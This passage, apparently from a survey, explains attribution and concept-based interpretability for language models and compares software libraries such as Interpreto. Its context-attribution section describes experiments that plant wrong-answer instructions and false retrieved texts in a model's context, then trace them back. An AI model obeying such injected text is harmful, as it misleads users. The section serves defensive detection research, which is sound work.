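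Jourdan and colleagues compared COCKATIEL's concepts with human annotations of 994 beer reviews. The model was trained only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3 out of 5, but some concepts matched passages about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score was 47, compared with 41 for ConRAT, a model trained to produce explanations along with its predictions. COCKATIEL scored higher because it found more of the annotated passages, although the passages ConRAT selected were more often correct. For each aspect, the comparison used the concept that best matched the annotations in the same dataset, which favours COCKATIEL. The comparison shows that people can recognise the concepts, but not that the model relied on them.

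One test of whether the model relies on the concepts removed them from the activations of film reviews. Removing them in order of Sobol importance changed the output faster than removing them in random order. The three most important concepts for positive reviews were named "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and "good comedie of family movie". The last two names give some information about what the model responds to, but "the favorite movie" nearly restates the label.

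### Naming concepts, and why names go wrong

Jourdan and colleagues chose these names by hand after looking at the highlighted words, and they acknowledge that another reader might choose different ones. None of the calculations so far depend on the names, which are additional claims about the directions.

The simplest automatic way to describe a concept is to list the words that activate it most strongly. ConSim uses the top five among reasonably frequent words, and also the bottom five if the concept's activation can be negative. This works for concepts tied to vocabulary, such as sport, but barely works for sarcasm, which depends on whole sentences. For a decoder, one can also multiply the concept's direction by the output matrix $W_U$ and list the tokens whose logits it raises most. This second list can differ from the first because it describes how the concept affects the next token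 rather than what activates the concept.

To name a concept, the analyst collects the passages with the largest coefficients and looks for what they have in common. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token against directions for known concepts and found that many tokens inside a passage labelled "joy" scored no higher than tokens elsewhere. Only the few highest scores were reliable, which gives some support for concentrating on the top examples. Detecting emotions in text from these tokens alone gave an F1 score of 0.45, compared with 0.28 for an average over all tokens. However, a name based on the top examples may not fit the many weaker activations, which also contribute to the output.

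A language model can label the directions instead, usually by reading each direction's top examples. ConSim tests a variant in which a language model first proposes concepts and writes sentences for each. Each direction then gets the label of the concept whose sentences activate it most. This variant needs fewer calls to the language model, but it gives every direction a label even if none of the proposed concepts fits.

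Suppose a concept is labeled "family comedies" but is also strongly active on reviews of war films. The model may treat both kinds of film alike because both received good reviews in its training data, in which case the mixed concept is an accurate finding and only the label is too narrow. Or the dictionary may have merged two concepts that the model keeps apart, for example because it had room for only 20. Or the direction may represent "films that made the reviewer cry", and whoever named it saw five passages that all happened to be about comedies.

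Each of these explanations needs a different check. Reading passages with medium as well as high coefficients can expose a bad name without changing anything else. Fitting a larger dictionary, or using a different method to fit one, may separate the two kinds of film. If they stay together in every dictionary, a probe can be trained to tell them apart. A probe that fails would suggest that the layer does not represent the difference, at least not linearly. If the probe succeeds, the problem is more likely to be in the dictionary, although the model might still not use the difference.

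## Explaining generated text, long inputs and larger models

If a chatbot reads a 10,000-token report and writes a 200-token answer, a table that scores every prompt token for every answer token contains two million numbers. Most attribution methods that work on a BERT classifier also work on such a model, but users must choose more carefully which output to explain, and the computation required limits how finely they can divide the input.

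### What a score refers to

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score for generated text has no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the quantity being explained, what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If only the prompt can receive credit and the earlier French words are held fixed, most goes to "black".

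A third option is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the scores for the whole answer are therefore the column sums of the table, as long as the answer's own tokens stay fixed.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to short answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, gave to 120 questions. When all earlier tokens could receive attribution, the model's own answer tokens received 29% of it and the question received 25%. Another 10% went to the system prompt and the rest to the chat-formatting tokens. Nguyen calls the mistake of treating such scores as evidence of the prompt's influence the "self-attribution fallacy". For example, a developer might conclude that an invented fact in a summary had nothing to do with the source document because the summary's preceding words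 received most of the attribution.

Fixing the answer tokens also changed how the prompt tokens ranked, and the rankings with and without this change had a correlation of only 0.63. Rankings based on the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a correlation of 0.57, and the correlation between rankings based on the log-probability and the probability was 0.47. The gradients of these last two quantities are proportional at any single input, but their rankings can differ because Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path, and the probability gives more weight to points where the token is already likely.

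### Why this token and not another

A contrastive target is the difference between the logits of two possible tokens, $a$ and $b$. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_a - z_b = \log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

The softmax denominator cancels, so the explanation ignores words that only make some third token more or less likely. With occlusion, Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, the contrastive score of a word is its score for $a$ minus its score for $b$. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a method gives these scores to three of the words:

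| Word | Score for "are" | Score for "is" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "keys" | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| "cabinet" | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

"Cabinet" made the model more likely to write "is", but an explanation of "are" alone suggests that the noun supported "are". Its positive score for "are" probably reflects that both verbs fit after a noun. Nguyen reports that in 2022 Yin and Neubig found contrastive explanations easier to interpret. However, the analyst has to choose the alternative, and contrasting "are" with "were" would explain the choice of tense instead of number.

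### The cost of a 10,000-token prompt

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a 10,000-token prompt, that is $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or about one second on an Nvidia A100 processor at half its peak speed. A gradient takes roughly three times as long. If each sentence has 25 tokens, explaining one answer takes approximately the following amounts of computation.

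| Method | Unit | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | token | 10,001 runs | 2.8 hours |
| Occlusion | sentence | 401 runs | 7 minutes |
| Linear fit to altered copies | sentence | 64 runs | 1 minute |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | token | 50 gradients | 2.5 minutes |

As with class labels, the same occlusion runs explain every answer token, but Integrated Gradients needs new gradients for each one. Explaining 200 answer tokens separately with Integrated Gradients would therefore take more than eight hours, while explaining the log-probability of the whole answer takes 2.5 minutes.

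The more elaborate method in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds two measures for each token, how sharply the log-probability curves around its embedding and how much the prediction changes when the token is masked. It then multiplies the sum by a form of attention rollout. The paper reports that processing 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, took 1,230 seconds. Splitting the texts into overlapping 512-token windows cut this to 690 seconds, and approximating the curvature as well cut it to 580.

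The savings are plausible, but the absolute times are hard to reconcile with the method. Masking 2,048 tokens one at a time would take an A100 more than a minute per text even at peak speed, but the reported time is 1.2 seconds. The paper also reports identical times for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Windows also reduce accuracy, since they can miss interactions between distant parts of a text.

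### Attributing an answer to sentences in the prompt

Someone checking a long answer usually wants to know which sentence or document it came from. Context attribution gives scores to these larger units, called sources. ContextCite, a method from 2024, does this with a version of LIME, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe as the starting point for their own work. It removes random sets of sources and computes the probability $P_v$ of the original answer each time, where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ remains and 0 otherwise. It then fits a linear formula by minimising

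$$\sum_v \Big(\log\frac{P_v}{1-P_v} - b - \sum_i w_i v_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. By default, ContextCite uses 64 altered copies, too few to determine 400 weights by ordinary regression. The penalty $\lambda$ makes estimating the weights feasible by setting most of them to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences affected the answer.

ContextCite has to repeat this work for every answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' newer method, AT2, learns once how to predict the effects of removing text from attention weights. If $\bar a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that the answer pays to source $s$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, the source's score is

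$$w_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\,\bar a_{lh}(s)$$

AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ per head so that the scores match the measured effects of removing random sets of tokens. It removes a token by blocking attention to it, which leaves the positions of the other tokens unchanged.

Training AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each takes about 64,000 runs, as many as fitting a separate formula with 32 runs for each of 2,000 answers. After training, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run for each answer. On summarisation and question answering, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it about as accurate as separate fits that used many more runs, and consistently better than a plain average of attention weights. This partly answers the objections to attention as an explanation, because the coefficients come from experiments that remove text. However, they may not carry over to very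 different tasks, because different heads may matter there.

Both methods can score sentences with little computation, but a user may also want to know which words in a sentence mattered. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which scores large units of text first and divides only the most important ones. In the 10,000-token example, occluding each sentence and then each word in the top five sentences would take about 526 runs instead of 10,001. But the method never examines the words in a low-scoring sentence, even if one supported the answer and another opposed it.

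MExGen can use occlusion, a local form of Shapley values, or C-LIME, a version of LIME that removes only a few units at a time (unrelated to the C-LIME that adds Gaussian noise). Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of each text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, an existing tool for long texts, on seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. On questions put to Llama-3-8B, for example, MExGen scored 56.4 with C-LIME and 54.9 with simple occlusion, while PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. Because the two MExGen scores are close, the choice of units may matter more than the choice of formula.

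### Searching a long context for the responsible text

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) divides the sources into groups, scores each group as a unit, keeps the best $K$ groups and splits them in half. It repeats this until each remaining group contains one source. With 400 sentences and $K=5$, the search begins with eight groups of 50 and scores at most 68 groups. If it estimates Shapley values from ten random orders, it needs about 680 runs, compared with about 4,000 for scoring all 400 sentences the same way.

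TracLLM also changes the Shapley calculation by averaging only each group's largest contributions across the random orders, for example the top fifth. This makes it easier to find sentences that matter only when a related sentence is already present, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on documents of about 11,000 words. They inserted an instruction in five places, telling the model to give a wrong answer, then tried to find the 100-word passages that contained it. In another test, they added five false texts to a database from which the model retrieved 50 texts per question. The table shows the share of selected texts that were malicious and the average time per example on Llama-3.1-8B, for one dataset from each test.

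| Method | Inserted instructions | Time | False texts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 s | 0.11 | 2 s |
| Leave one text out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.24 | 33 s |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.68 | 456 s | 0.82 | 152 s |
| ContextCite, 500 copies | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.83 | 180 s |
| Each text on its own | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.87 | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.89 | 144 s |

TracLLM had the best results, but showing the model one text at a time did nearly as well with about 1% of the computation. Much of this is explained by the test design, in which each malicious text was usually enough to produce the wrong answer. Each was therefore easy to detect on its own, and removing it changed little while the others remained. If an answer requires combining "Alice is taller than Bob" with "Bob is taller than Charlie", neither sentence supports it alone, and removing either one should have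 a large effect. The table therefore does not show which method is best for ordinary answers. ContextCite was run with 500 copies to match TracLLM's computation, and would have taken roughly 50 seconds with its default of 64.

Attention weights can make this kind of search much faster. *AttnTrace*, by Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), scores each text using only the few tokens that receive the most attention, since most tokens in an important text receive little. It repeats this on random subsets of the context, because several texts that support the same answer would otherwise split the attention. On one dataset, it found malicious instructions with a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100.

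### Models available only through an API

Companies often provide a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. Outsiders without access to the model's weights can't compute gradients, read attention weights or apply a concept dictionary. Methods that alter the input still work, but many APIs don't report the probability of a given answer.

MExGen can instead let the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. The scores depend on the similarity measure. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained news summaries from a small model whose probabilities were available, scores based on five such measures had correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 with scores based on log-probabilities. Some difference is expected because the two approaches measure different things. If the model writes "automobile" instead of "car",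 the probability of the original answer may have fallen sharply even though the meaning is the same. Writing a new answer each time takes longer than scoring an existing one.

Another option is to ask the model which parts of the prompt it used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, rank the parts of news articles by their importance to its summaries. On one dataset, its rankings scored 13.5, close to the 14.1 of MExGen's C-LIME. On another, they scored 10.5, compared with 12.7 for C-LIME. This method takes little compute and gives a first impression, but an attacker who can insert instructions into the prompt can also tell the model to cite the wrong text.

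When the original model is inaccessible, AttnTrace runs the same prompt and answer through an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B. This can find an inserted instruction that would mislead many models, but it is much weaker evidence about why the original model wrote a particular sentence, because the attention weights come from a different model.

### Answers the model already knew

A document can support an answer without influencing it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual passage stating that a command works in an old version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage barely changes the answer, so the passage gets an attribution score near zero, just as an irrelevant passage would.

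Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, TracLLM and two other methods before and after training models on material that also appeared in the prompts. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the passage rankings from before and after training was 0.36 to 0.43, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings and the top positions count most. They regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score.

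I think whether a near-zero attribution score for a source document is misleading depends on what the user wants to know. If the question is what influenced the model, the score may be correct. If the user wants a citation to check the answer against, the score is misleading, and a method that looks for supporting text would be more suitable. Running the model without the documents helps to interpret low scores. If the model gives the same answer, the low scores don't show that the documents are irrelevant.

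### Influence along a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. AT2 can attribute the final answer to these steps, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call thought attribution. But a user may want to know which parts of the prompt led to the steps, and attribution scores for the prompt alone don't show this if the answer tokens depend mainly on the steps.

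Walker and Ewetz (2025) connect the two stages in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their method, CAGE, applies an ordinary attribution method to every generated token or sentence, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Each edge in the resulting attribution graph gives one piece of text's share of the influence on a later piece.

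Suppose a model reads sentences A and B, writes one reasoning step and then answers. The step gets 0.9 of its influence from A and 0.1 from B. The answer gets 0.8 from the step and 0.1 from each sentence. Direct scores would treat A and B as equally important. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the step:

$$A:\; 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

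For longer chains, it adds up all paths at once. If $M$ is the matrix of shares, with a row for each piece of text being explained, the total influence is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I-M)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because influence only passes from earlier to later text.

Across several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% over direct scores, and 134% in the best case. The calculation has some of the same limitations as attention rollout. It assumes that shares multiply along a path, but a step can depend on A for its wording while the answer uses only a number that the step took from B. Multiplying the shares would then give A too much credit. The calculation also discards negative scores, so it cannot show that a sentence counted against the answer.

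### What changes with larger models

The mixture-of-experts design used in some large models causes problems for gradient methods. A mixture-of-experts layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the choice of experts can change abruptly, and gradients do not capture such jumps.

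In OLMoE-1B-7B, which has this design, Nguyen found that the scores missed the correct total by a median of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. The usual advice to take more steps until the scores add up may therefore fail on models with this design. Keeping the experts chosen for the real input reduced the error to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200, but the explanation then leaves out why the model chose those experts.

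There is little good evidence on how model size itself affects attribution. Pramanik and colleagues compared ten methods on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On one dataset, Integrated Gradients had a faithfulness score between 1.2 and 2.0 on the three smaller models but only 0.13 on the largest, while ContextCite stayed between 1.1 and 1.9. Gradients may become less reliable in very large models, but these four models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The paper's figures also need independent confirmation, because it reports values of up to 5.1 for another measure that by definition cannot exceed 1.

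### Concept dictionaries for small and large models

The amount of computation a concept explanation needs depends mostly on the dictionary. For a BERT-size classifier, an analyst might collect activations from 10,000 excerpts and use NMF to find 20 concepts. The activations form a matrix with 10,000 rows and 768 columns, and a few hundred rounds of fitting take around $3 \times 10^{11}$ operations. An ordinary computer can run the classifier on the excerpts and fit the dictionary in minutes.

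Twenty concepts may be enough to describe film reviews, but a general-purpose model deals with far more subjects. An SAE with 65,536 concepts, trained on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, would have about 537 million parameters. Collecting activations for a billion tokens would take $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and training the SAE would take another $3.2 \times 10^{18}$, at about six operations per parameter per token. An A100 running at half its peak speed would need about 34 hours for both steps.

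Repeating this for all 32 layers would take about nine days, since one run of the model can supply activations for every layer. Storage may be a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per number, the activations take up about 8 terabytes for one layer and 260 terabytes for all 32, unless the software trains the SAEs while the model runs and discards the activations once it has used them.

As with AT2, most of the computation happens before the first explanation. Applying the finished SAE to one layer adds about 7% to the computation needed to run the model, so researchers who can download a trained SAE avoid nearly all of the computation. But if 50 concepts are active for each token, a 10,000-token prompt produces half a million coefficients in a single layer, and the analyst needs to rank them by their contribution to a chosen target before reading any.

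## Software that implements the methods

Free Python libraries implement most of the methods described so far and can explain a trained model's output with a few lines of code. Such short code relies on the library's built-in choices for many details, such as what replaces a removed word, so two libraries can return different scores under the same method name.

### From a sentence to a list of scores

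Interpreto implements both attribution and concept-based explanations for text models in the format of Hugging Face, a company that hosts most openly available language models. Poché and colleagues presented it in July 2026 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics.

The user supplies a model and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Every attribution method then goes through the same three stages. The library first builds altered inputs, which are copies with missing words for LIME and points on the line from the baseline for Integrated Gradients. It then runs the model on them in batches and computes gradients if the method needs them. Finally, it combines the results by subtraction for occlusion, regression for LIME or averaging for Integrated Gradients. Interpreto's *API* documentation calls the first-stage component the perturbator and the last-stage component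 the aggregator. To add a method, a researcher usually has to write only these two components.

Methods that alter the text can remove a whole word at once, so the word gets a single score. Gradient methods score each token, so when a word is split into several tokens, the library merges their scores afterwards.

The library also needs something to replace a removed word. Jourdan and Poché, in *Interpreto attribution tutorial*, run occlusion on a BERT film-review classifier, and the software prints a message that it is creating new embeddings from the mean and covariance of the existing ones. This suggests that Interpreto adds its own token to the vocabulary to stand in for missing text. If so, the model never saw this token in training and may respond unusually to the altered texts.

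### Defaults that change the scores

Interpreto explains logits unless the user asks for probabilities or log-probabilities. For gradient methods, it also merges token scores into word scores, and its documentation gives the mean as the default. Suppose the tokenizer splits "breathtaking" into three pieces with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, while "good" is one token with a score of 0.5. The sum gives "breathtaking" 1.2, but the mean gives it 0.4 and ranks it below "good". The mean also breaks completeness, so users who chose Integrated Gradients for that property need the sum to preserve it.

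When tokens are grouped, the Captum library can copy a group's score to every element in the group. Adding up those copies counts the group's score several times.

Another setting determines whether gradient methods multiply the gradient by the input. For Saliency, this is the choice between the gradient alone and gradient × input. Without the multiplication, Integrated Gradients scores no longer sum to the change in output. Interpreto multiplies by default according to Poché and colleagues and its page on Integrated Gradients, but the general API page lists the opposite default. The sources also differ on whether the default unit is the word or the token. Some of these pages probably describe earlier versions. It is safest to set both options explicitly and report them with the method's name.

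### What Interpreto covers

Interpreto has ten attribution methods. Four alter the text (occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol indices) and six use gradients (Saliency, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, SmoothGrad, SquareGrad and VarGrad). It has no methods based on relevance propagation or attention weights.

The attribution methods work on classifiers and on decoders that generate text. The concept methods also work on encoder-decoders and models that predict masked words, so a T5 translation model can be explained with concepts but not with attributions. Poché and colleagues tested 16 architectures, from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. They also ran the methods on small hand-built models to check that the explanations were correct, which tests the code better than judging whether the highlights look plausible.

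The library covers every step of concept-based explanation, from splitting the model to scoring importance. It uses the packages NNsight to collect activations and Overcomplete for most of the dictionaries. According to the paper, the library offers 15 ways to define concepts. Besides the dictionary methods already described, they include single neurons, a third form of NMF and a fifth kind of sparse autoencoder. Users can name concepts using the model's vocabulary, the texts that activate a concept most, or a language model that reads those texts. Users can score importance by the gradient alone or by the gradient multiplied by the concept's coefficient.

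Computing an attribution typically takes seconds. A small concept-based analysis takes minutes on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, and training a large sparse autoencoder can take hours.

Interpreto includes two deletion-type metrics for attribution, Deletion and Insertion, and seven metrics for concepts. Jourdan and Poché warn that the attribution metrics need about 1,000 texts to give stable results. In their tutorial, they also label a high Deletion score and a low Insertion score as better, which reverses the usual reading. Either Interpreto computes these scores in an unusual way or the labels are wrong. A user can find out which by scoring a sensible ranking of words and then its reverse.

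### An attribution run: "thrilled"

Poché and colleagues illustrate attribution with a BERT model that assigns one of six emotions to a text. They create a LIME explainer with default settings and pass it the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" and the numbers of all six classes. Without the class numbers, the library would explain only the predicted class.

The model predicts joy, and LIME attributes this mainly to "thrilled". In the notebook, the user can select any of the six emotions and see the words highlighted for it. Without the exclamation mark, the sentence has seven words and only 128 possible copies, so running the model on every copy would remove the sampling error.

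The result is plausible, but the example contains no evidence that it is faithful. The paper also describes a practitioner debugging an emotion classifier. KernelSHAP's highlights don't help, because they pick out reasonable words even where the predictions are wrong. Concept explanations then suggest that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and further checks show that two data sources number the classes differently. A table of true and predicted labels would probably have revealed this sooner.

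### A concept run on news articles

In *Classification Concept-based Explanation Tutorial*, Poché explains the predictions of DistilBERT, a six-layer relative of BERT, trained to sort AG News articles into four classes. The code splits the model after its last layer, collects the CLS activations of 1,000 articles and uses ICA to find 50 concepts. To rank the concepts, it multiplies each concept's coefficient by its gradient, takes the absolute value and averages over the articles. The tutorial's table shows the top concept for each class and the five words that activate it most.

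| Class | Importance | Top words |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.091 | serbia-montenegro, nato, liechtenstein, nikkei, ossetia |
| Sports | 0.111 | phelps, 200-meter, batter, inning, homered |
| Business | 0.084 | pharmacare, procurement, costly, sector, marketer |
| Sci/Tech | 0.057 | phelps, 200-meter, batter, inning, homered |

The top concept for Sci/Tech is the one for Sports, most likely because words about sport lower the Sci/Tech logit, not because the model confuses the two topics. The absolute average hides whether a concept counts for or against a class, so printing the signed average next to it would help.

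Because the CLS activation describes a whole text, the library finds a concept's top words by running each word through the model as a separate text. The model was trained on full articles, so its response to "armadillo" alone (a top word for one of the Sports concepts) may be weak evidence of how it processes full articles.

Poché then tries to find concepts that do more than reproduce the classes, using Semi-NMF to learn 20 concepts within each class. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, reads 20 examples for each concept and writes a label. These are among the top five for World:

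- "Diverse topics unified by factual reporting and event-focused language" (importance 0.088)
- "Consistent focus on named entities, events, and quotations" (0.086)
- "Recurring topics and formal reporting language" (0.082)

All three labels would fit almost any news article. The labelling model probably described what its 20 examples shared, and examples from one class of news share a journalistic style. Some labels are more informative. The second Sci/Tech concept is about environmental impacts, species and conservation, although the first is about references to "entities, events, or dates".

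The tutorial also explains the model's prediction for one invented sentence about cheap bio-engineered running shoes, which the model assigns to Sci/Tech. The most important concept is "Factual, technical, and headline-like language with specific details". The user cannot tell from this concept whether "bio-engineered" outweighed "running", a question that a simple occlusion run would have addressed.

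This part of the code has a bug that anyone copying it would need to fix. It computes importance with the predicted class's dictionary but looks up the labels with a variable left over from an earlier loop, which always points to Sci/Tech. The example works because the predicted class is Sci/Tech. For a sentence classified as Sports, the code would print Sci/Tech labels next to the importance of Sports concepts.

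Vague labels also appear outside news. In *Classification Demonstration*, Poché applies the same procedure to the emotion classifier and gets labels such as "Expressive emotional states" for fear and "Expressive emotional awareness" for surprise. In a third run, on the small generative model Qwen3-0.6B, about half of the first ten labels are variants of "proper noun" or "named entity".

One of the library's metrics, ConSim, measures whether an explanation helps a language model predict the classifier's outputs. The average score over ten repetitions was 0.29 with the 50 ICA concepts and 0.28 without concepts. Poché takes this as confirmation that the concepts were hard to interpret. However, they were perfectly reproducible, since a second ICA fit on the same activations gave a stability score of 1.0. The tutorial does not report a ConSim score for the concepts that GPT-4.1-nano labelled.

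Poché and colleagues acknowledge that such labels depend heavily on the prompt and that nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the model, the dictionary or the label is at fault. They also warn that similar scores from different attribution methods can mean different things, and advise users to compare several methods using metrics.

### Planned features

The paper lists several additions in development: probes and CAVs for user-specified concepts, metrics for the quality of concept names, more attribution methods, and a way to trace concepts back to input words. Version 0.4.20 of Interpreto, current in May 2026, still listed TCAV and the tracing of concepts to input words as future features and had no metric for the quality of concept names. It therefore could not run all of COCKATIEL, although Jourdan, one of the library's two lead authors, developed that method. Circuit analysis and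 the attribution of outputs to training data will remain outside the library's scope.

### Choosing among the libraries

Several libraries have a function that Interpreto lacks. Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability* module computes TCAV scores from user-supplied concept examples. Inseq specialises in generated text and can extract attention weights and run gradient and perturbation methods. LXT provides relevance propagation for Hugging Face models. It also works on models compressed to four bits per parameter if the software sums relevance at 16-bit precision to avoid numerical errors.

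EvalxNLP (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a library for comparing attribution methods on text classifiers. It includes three datasets in which people marked the words that justify each label, so it can measure plausibility as well as faithfulness. On film reviews, DeepLIFT (a method that compares activations with those for a baseline input) did best overall on faithfulness and SHAP on plausibility. EvalxNLP can also use a language model to describe the scores in words. The 20 people who tried the library rated it favourably, but they used a version without this feature.

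The table combines information from Poché and colleagues and from Dhaini and colleagues, who each compared their own library with its competitors. The counts for Captum and ferret date from 2025.

| Library | Main function | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shapley values, with plots | models of any kind, including text |
| Captum | 22 attribution methods, TCAV, two metrics | models written in PyTorch |
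| Inseq | attribution for each generated token | translation and other text generation |
| ferret | five attribution methods, six metrics | text classifiers |
| EvalxNLP | eight attribution methods, metrics, annotated data | text classifiers |
| LXT | relevance propagation | large Hugging Face models |
| NNsight | reading and changing activations | experiments inside a model |
| TransformerLens | reading and changing activations | experiments inside a model |
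| SAELens | training sparse autoencoders | learning large dictionaries |
| Delphi | naming concepts with a language model and scoring the names | dictionaries that already exist |
| Neuronpedia | interactive reference for neurons and concepts | looking up concepts without training anything |

A researcher can build a concept explanation by combining NNsight, SAELens and Delphi, each of which handles one step. This takes more work than using Interpreto but is probably better for a large generative model, because the three tools were built for such models. Interpreto is simpler for a BERT-size classifier.

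Many of these libraries share code. Inseq and EvalxNLP both use Captum's gradient methods, so identical scores from the two do not independently confirm that the calculation is right.

### Plots that garble right-to-left text

Plotting errors can also make an explanation hard to read. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that the standard SHAP and LIME plots show Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu words with their letters in reverse order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, the plots also separate letters that should join. The scores are correct, and the errors come from Matplotlib, the plotting library that both tools use.

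To measure how badly plotting garbles words, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels, had text-recognition software read them back and counted the characters it got wrong. An error rate near 1 means that the word can no longer be read from the label. They tested the default plots and a common workaround, in which the programmer joins and reorders the letters before plotting.

| Language | Default, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 |
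|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixes the default plots. For Hebrew and Urdu, the recognition software now makes no more errors on them than on correctly drawn text. But the new version reorders the letters itself, so code that includes the workaround now reverses them twice and produces unreadable labels with no error message. Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly under both versions, although the plots still run from left to right and no native speakers have tested them.

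The classifiers were simple models based on word counts, but the fault is in how Matplotlib draws labels, so it also affects plots for transformers. Transformers add another problem because they split words into pieces, and a piece of a word in Arabic script has no correct form on its own. In languages written in this script, labels are legible only if the pieces are merged into whole words.

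## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one cannot in general conclude from a positive SHAP or Integrated Gradients score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score near zero that the feature does not matter. Users often draw these conclusions. Liu and colleagues, for example, inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules for cancer trials had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

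### The problem with a single feature

If a model has one numerical input $x$, a complete method must give that input the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$ between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline $x'$, because there are no other inputs to assign any of it to. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the same for a model that has many inputs but uses only one, provided the method gives unused inputs a score of zero. The difference depends only on the output at these two points, so it gives no information about the slope at either. The table shows four models at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0.

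| Model | Score | Slope at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $2x - x^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 |
| $x^2 - x$ | 0 | 1 |

The score can be 1 whether the output rises, levels off or falls at $x = 1$. The model $x^2 - x$ gets a score of 0, even though its output rises as fast at $x = 1$ as the output of the model $x$.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

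The theorem treats the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user sees only the scores and must decide between two claims about the model, for example that the output rises or that it falls as one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the claim that the output rises, in the worst case over all models for which this is true. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for models whose output falls. For any way of using the scores,

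$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 on both. A rule that recognises every rising model at least 90% of the time must misclassify some falling model at least 90% of the time.

In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the input can occur with any score. They fix the behaviour near the input, then change the model further away, where the baseline lies, until the score has the required value. The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks satisfy the second condition.

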